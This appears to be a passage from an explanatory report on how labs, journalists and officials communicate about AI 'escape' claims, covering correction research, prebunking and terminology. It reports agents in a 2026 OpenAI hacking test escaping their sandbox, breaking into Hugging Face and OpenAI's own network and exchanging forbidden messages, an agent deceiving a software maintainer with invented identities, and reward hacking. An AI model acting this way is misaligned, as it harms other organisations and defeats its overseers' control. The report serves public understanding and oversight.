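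### Correcting a false story

People often keep relying on a claim after accepting that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Lewandowsky and colleagues give the example of someone who hears that a relative got food poisoning at a restaurant and later learns that this was wrong. The person remembers the correction but may still avoid the restaurant. Similarly, a reader who knows that the Air Force never ran Colonel Hamilton's simulation might still think of it when a pollster asks about armed drones.

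A bare denial leaves people without an explanation of what happened, so they tend to fall back on the old one. Lewandowsky and colleagues recommend supplying a true explanation that is no more complicated than the false one. Their format has four parts, and a correction of the drone story could follow it like this:

1. Fact: "A colonel described an imaginary drone to show how a bad scoring rule can go wrong."
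2. Warning, with the myth stated once: "A false version of the story claims that this happened in an Air Force simulation."
3. Fallacy: "People believed it because the colonel ran AI tests and talked as if he had seen this one. He was the only source, and he has since said he misspoke."
4. Fact: "The Air Force says it never ran the simulation. But programs do exploit bad scoring rules, like one that paused Tetris so it could never lose."

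The last sentence is there because some people who debunked the drone story dismissed the scoring problem along with the event.

Lewandowsky and colleagues report that corrections only occasionally backfire and strengthen the belief they were meant to weaken, and that nobody can reliably predict when. Communicators used to worry about this effect, but researchers who tried hard to produce it just by making a myth more familiar failed. Stating the myth once, immediately before correcting it, seems to help. Repeating a myth without correcting it is risky, because people tend to believe what they have heard often, even from a source they know to be unreliable.

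Communicators can still sensibly ignore a false story that hardly anyone has heard. Linda Moulton Howe's robot story needed no public rebuttal while only her conference audience knew it, but it needed one once it went viral.

Even a detailed correction wears off, so communicators have to repeat it. It may also change what people believe without changing how they feel or act. The format suits claims that are simply false, but several escape stories are partly true. When the facts are too complicated to state in a few words, Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest starting with what is wrong with the claim. Shashank Joshi did something like this when he added the caveats he had left out of his article about Mythos.

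### Warning people in advance

Prebunking means warning people about a false claim or a misleading technique before they encounter it. In one experiment that Lewandowsky and colleagues describe, people learned how the tobacco industry had used fake experts to cast doubt on the harms of smoking. They were then harder to mislead with the same trick about climate change. If such transfer is common, a lesson about one fake robot video could help people resist the next one.

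Warnings have a moderate effect. Banas and Rains (2010), a meta-analysis cited in the handbook, combined 54 comparisons and found that warnings increased resistance to persuasion by an average of 0.43 standard deviations compared with no warning. At that size, the average warned person would resist persuasion better than about two-thirds of people who had not been warned.

Warnings may also wear off within months. Maertens and colleagues, also cited in the handbook, found that people who played a game about misinformation techniques rated fake headlines as less reliable than people who played Tetris did. The benefit lasted at least three months when the researchers tested people regularly, but in a second experiment without regular tests it was no longer detectable after two months. A warning may therefore do little after three months unless someone repeats it.

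*Prebunk*, which the fact-checking site Lead Stories published on September 22, 2026, covers a series of AI-made videos of runaway medical robots. The robots wear blue hospital gowns and dodge pedestrians as police chase them through a city, often with captions like those on live TV news. One post on X said that the robot "turned and ran on its own" and that the scene wasn't staged. Other posts carried tags such as #AIVideo, so some viewers presumably knew the videos were a joke.

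Lead Stories listed the features the videos share and explained that a maker can model a robot's movements on film of a human athlete. This is close to the technique researchers have tested, and it could help viewers recognize new videos. But one of the videos was already nine days old, so for many people the article came as a correction.

The article also advises readers to look for glitches, such as a shop called "Policeice" and a road with "ARECN" painted on it. That advice will stop working once video generators can spell, and someone who has learned to rely on it may then trust a fake because its signs look right. Checking whether the police, the hospital or a local newspaper reported a chase will probably work for longer, though Lead Stories doesn't report testing its approach.

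### Five questions for an escape claim

Before repeating a claim that an AI system has escaped, a communicator should try to answer these questions:

1. Who ran the system, and for what purpose?
2. Which safeguards were on?
3. What did it do outside its limits?
4. Who besides the developer confirms this?
5. What is still unknown?

Nobody has tested this list. It is based on mistakes in earlier stories, and it overlaps with advice from the Associated Press. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026), the agency wants journalists to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect.

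Howe's story fails the first question, because she never named the company, and it also fails the fourth. For a real incident, some answers are usually available on the first day and better ones later. On July 22, 2026, the German broadcaster DW ran a report by Fatimah under the headline "OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup". The table shows what a careful reporter could have written that day and what investigators had added by the end of August.

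| Question | Known on July 22 | Added by late August |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it, and why? | OpenAI, to measure how well its models could hack | Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release |
| Which safeguards were on? | A sandbox without direct internet access, but not the usual filters | OpenAI's monitors of models' reasoning were not running on this test |
| What did it do outside its limits? | Got onto the internet and took data from Hugging Face | Agents also exchanged forbidden messages and attacked OpenAI's own network |
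| Who else confirms it? | Hugging Face, which had detected the attack itself | Researchers from METR and Redwood Research |
| What is unknown? | The effect on customers, and whether anyone else was attacked | How often such attacks happen, and what is in records that outsiders have not seen |

A better headline of the same length would be:

> OpenAI says AI models it was testing hacked another company

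The opening sentence could be:

> OpenAI said on Tuesday that AI models it was testing for hacking ability, with some safeguards turned off, got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The next sentence should explain that Hugging Face had reported the break-in a week earlier without knowing who was responsible, and was still working out the effect on customers.

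The original headline is right that OpenAI's software hacked a startup. But it should mention the test instead of saying the software "went rogue," a phrase OpenAI had not used. The new version keeps "hacked" and is no gentler on the company. It also leaves out the motive, which investigators had not yet established. A reporter who mentioned a motive that day should have attributed it to OpenAI.

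### The dispute over "rogue" and "escape"

In August Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, wrote that phrases such as "going rogue" make "the challenge of control much harder than it already is". Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, quotes him and adds that such language is convenient for AI companies, because people who think a model acts for itself will hold its makers less responsible. Ahmed also objects to "escape" because it makes models sound like prisoners. He borrows the phrase "accountability laundering" from Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, who used it to describe how blame shifts among a system's designer, the company deploying it, the client and the user until nobody can say who is responsible.

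Salvaggio (2026), in *The System From Nowhere*, also criticizes descriptions of AI that leave out the people who designed it. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, thinks flattering language distorts policy as much as frightening language does, citing President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that AI should be called "super intelligence".

The Associated Press has long advised journalists not to attribute human characteristics to AI. The original guidance, which Meir announced in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, also reminds them that people with their own biases and aims build these systems. In September 2026 the AP Stylebook repeated the advice on X: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand."

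*AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) collected angry replies from people at AI companies. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style guide should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Dean Ball of OpenAI argued that AI systems clearly do think, and that any definition excluding a system that can solve the most famous open problems in mathematics must be wrong. Both work for companies that may gain from making AI sound impressive, but *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) mapped the dispute and found that employers don't predict people's views well. Two philosophers at Google DeepMind took opposite sides. One, Henry Shevlin, warned that people who think of these systems as mere tools will expect them to be more passive than they are.

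Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, gives the most practical argument for human-like language, which is that it predicts behavior. The agents that attacked Hugging Face divided up work, argued and gave up their own runs to help others. Goedecke argues that someone who thought of them as roughly human could have expected this, while someone who thought of them as ordinary programs would need a new theory for each behavior. But people also hoard resources and try to stay alive, so the comparison with humans would have fitted the opposite result just as well. *The Terminator* also treats a machine as human-like, and it would have led people to expect agents that fought to survive. A fairer test would have both sides write down their predictions before the next experiment.

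There is little evidence that human-like wording affects readers as the critics claim. Hou and colleagues found that it had almost no immediate effect, though their experiment can't rule out that hearing "rogue" for years affects people, or that the wording affects lawmakers. The critics' argument about responsibility is plausible, but it remains a judgment.

Avoiding human-like language can also mislead. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) recommend describing what people build a system to do and assigning agency to the people who use it, though they admit the results may be clunky. Applying this rule mechanically to the July incident would produce "OpenAI used its models to hack Hugging Face", which wrongly suggests that someone at OpenAI picked the target.

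Seth said that agents in a case involving Anthropic had done "exactly what human beings told them to do", which could lead listeners to make a similar mistake and assume the same of every case. Ahmed's own article describes a case that doesn't fit. An agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The institute called the agent's behavior deception, and a milder word would have hidden what happened.

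"Escape" is accurate for the July attack, but "got out of its test environment" is better because it specifies what the agents got out of. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) also described the models as breaking free of their constraints, which hints that they wanted freedom. On the day the technical reports came out, Fortune wrote that the agents had "escaped [OpenAI's] control" and elsewhere that they had hacked their way out of the test. The second description is more exact, since OpenAI could still shut the models down.

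"Rogue" is best used only in quotations. It can mean anything from a rebellion to a badly configured test, so a writer who has to replace it must find out what happened. A story can be just as alarming without the word. Furze (2026) argues in *Rogue AI* that none of the summer's incidents involved a rogue AI, and that this is why they should worry people.

Verbs for actions, such as "copied" or "logged in", are harmless. The Associated Press itself describes AI agents as designed to act autonomously (Roush, 2026, *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*). Verbs for thoughts need more care, but a reporter can quote logs when they exist. "The agent wrote that the attack was unauthorized" states a fact about a log without requiring anyone to decide whether machines think.

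### What each group can do

Some of the following advice rests on experiments, though on other topics, and it is marked as tested. The rest is judgment.

AI laboratories should put the most serious confirmed fact in the title of an announcement. OpenAI titled its July 21 statement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". A reader could not tell from this title that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Axios included that fact in its headline the same day, "OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models".

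Laboratories should also publish before they know everything, as long as they label the status of each claim. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* sorts claims into confirmed, assessed, unknown and corrected. An assessed claim is a named source's interpretation, such as OpenAI's view of why the models attacked. When Hugging Face changed its account of how long the attack had lasted, Dubach did not count this as a failure, because public accounts ought to change as evidence comes in, though changing it silently would have been one.

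He also recommends separate sentences for what an intruder could read, what it could alter and what reached the public. Hugging Face found that no unauthorized software had shipped, but the agents had obtained permission to change some of its code. A company that reported only the first fact would mislead customers, even though the fact was true.

A company is a poor judge of its own accident, and listeners know it. Lewandowsky and colleagues report that whether people trust the person correcting a claim may matter more than that person's expertise. This finding has been tested, and it supports METR's call after the attack for independent investigations into the causes of agents' misbehavior, reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such investigators need enough time. OpenAI had planned for METR and Redwood Research to spend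 two days on its premises, then invited them back twice when the data proved too limited, according to a passage that a reader quotes under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

Journalists should take care over headlines, since many people read nothing else. Even headlines phrased as questions can spread false beliefs. In a study that Lewandowsky and colleagues cite, questions hinting at a conspiracy behind the Zika virus were enough to make people believe in one. The headline "Has AI escaped?" could have the same effect, even if the answer in the article is no. Researchers have tested this advice on headlines, as well as the advice to explain why a claim is wrong instead of only labeling it false. Corrections should also be as prominent as the original error.

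Linking to the original documents helps readers check an account. Willison (2026) began his account of the July attack by listing the three that existed at the time: the paper describing the benchmark, Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's statement. Readers of the magazine report about the printer virus had no way to check it.

Officials often can't publish everything they know, but they can usually say whether an incident was an authorized test and whether a system got in or only found a weakness. They should say so under their own names. Before repeating a private briefing, legislators should check their wording with the person who gave it. Doing so might have spared Senator Warner and General Rudd a week of headlines about the NSA.

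When officials warn about a future danger, they should state how likely it is if they can, a practice that has been tested for weather warnings. Many AI risks have no defensible number, and in those cases officials should say the likelihood is unknown and explain what would change the assessment. They should also work out which safeguard failed before announcing a remedy.

Researchers should keep findings apart from opinions. One of the outside investigators did this in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post in which she calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". She stated that the opinions were hers and not those of her employer or fellow investigators. Wijk and colleagues open the investigators' report by stating that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so.

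Technical terms need the same care. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, the other Google DeepMind philosopher in Hurley's account, urged researchers to stop using "suicide" for an agent that shuts down. "Ended its own run" describes the event without implying that anything died. Researchers can still quote "permadeath" as evidence if an agent wrote it.

Researchers are also the only group who can test more of the advice that now rests on judgment. In a simple trial, they could give one group a plain denial of the drone story and another the four-part correction, then ask both groups about armed drones two months later.

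### Reassurances that expire

The assurance that reading an email could not infect a computer became false when mail programs changed. Reassurances about AI will become false in the same way if they depend on what the systems can't do yet, or on a barrier that nothing has yet got past.

OpenAI described its test environment as "highly isolated" in the same July statement that reported the models' escape. A month later, OpenAI said it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, but the agents had combined flaws nobody knew about. Both descriptions may have been sincere. A test of a barrier shows only that it withstood the attacks in that test, and a more capable model may try different ones. By September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that laboratories could no longer guarantee agents would stay inside their test environments.

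People who dislike hype also offer reassurances that may not hold up. In *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, Higgins (2026) argues that companies should be held responsible, but he bases this on the claim that AI cannot "take independent actions". A reader who finds that comforting will be badly prepared for an agent that chooses its own target. The Associated Press's reminder carries a similar risk if people take "do not understand" to mean "cannot do", because a program can use a stolen password whether or not it understands what a password is.

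Reassurances hold up better when communicators name the system, the evidence and the conditions. "ChatGPT would never do this" fails on all three counts. A better version is: "In OpenAI's tests after the attack, its models were more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. This may not hold for future models, or for people who run a model without those protections." The second sentence matters as much as the first because OpenAI expects many other models, including ones anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon.

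No experiment has compared the two kinds of reassurance about AI. Flat reassurance would probably calm more people at first, but it could reduce trust more once it proved wrong, as missed warnings did in the forecasting experiment.
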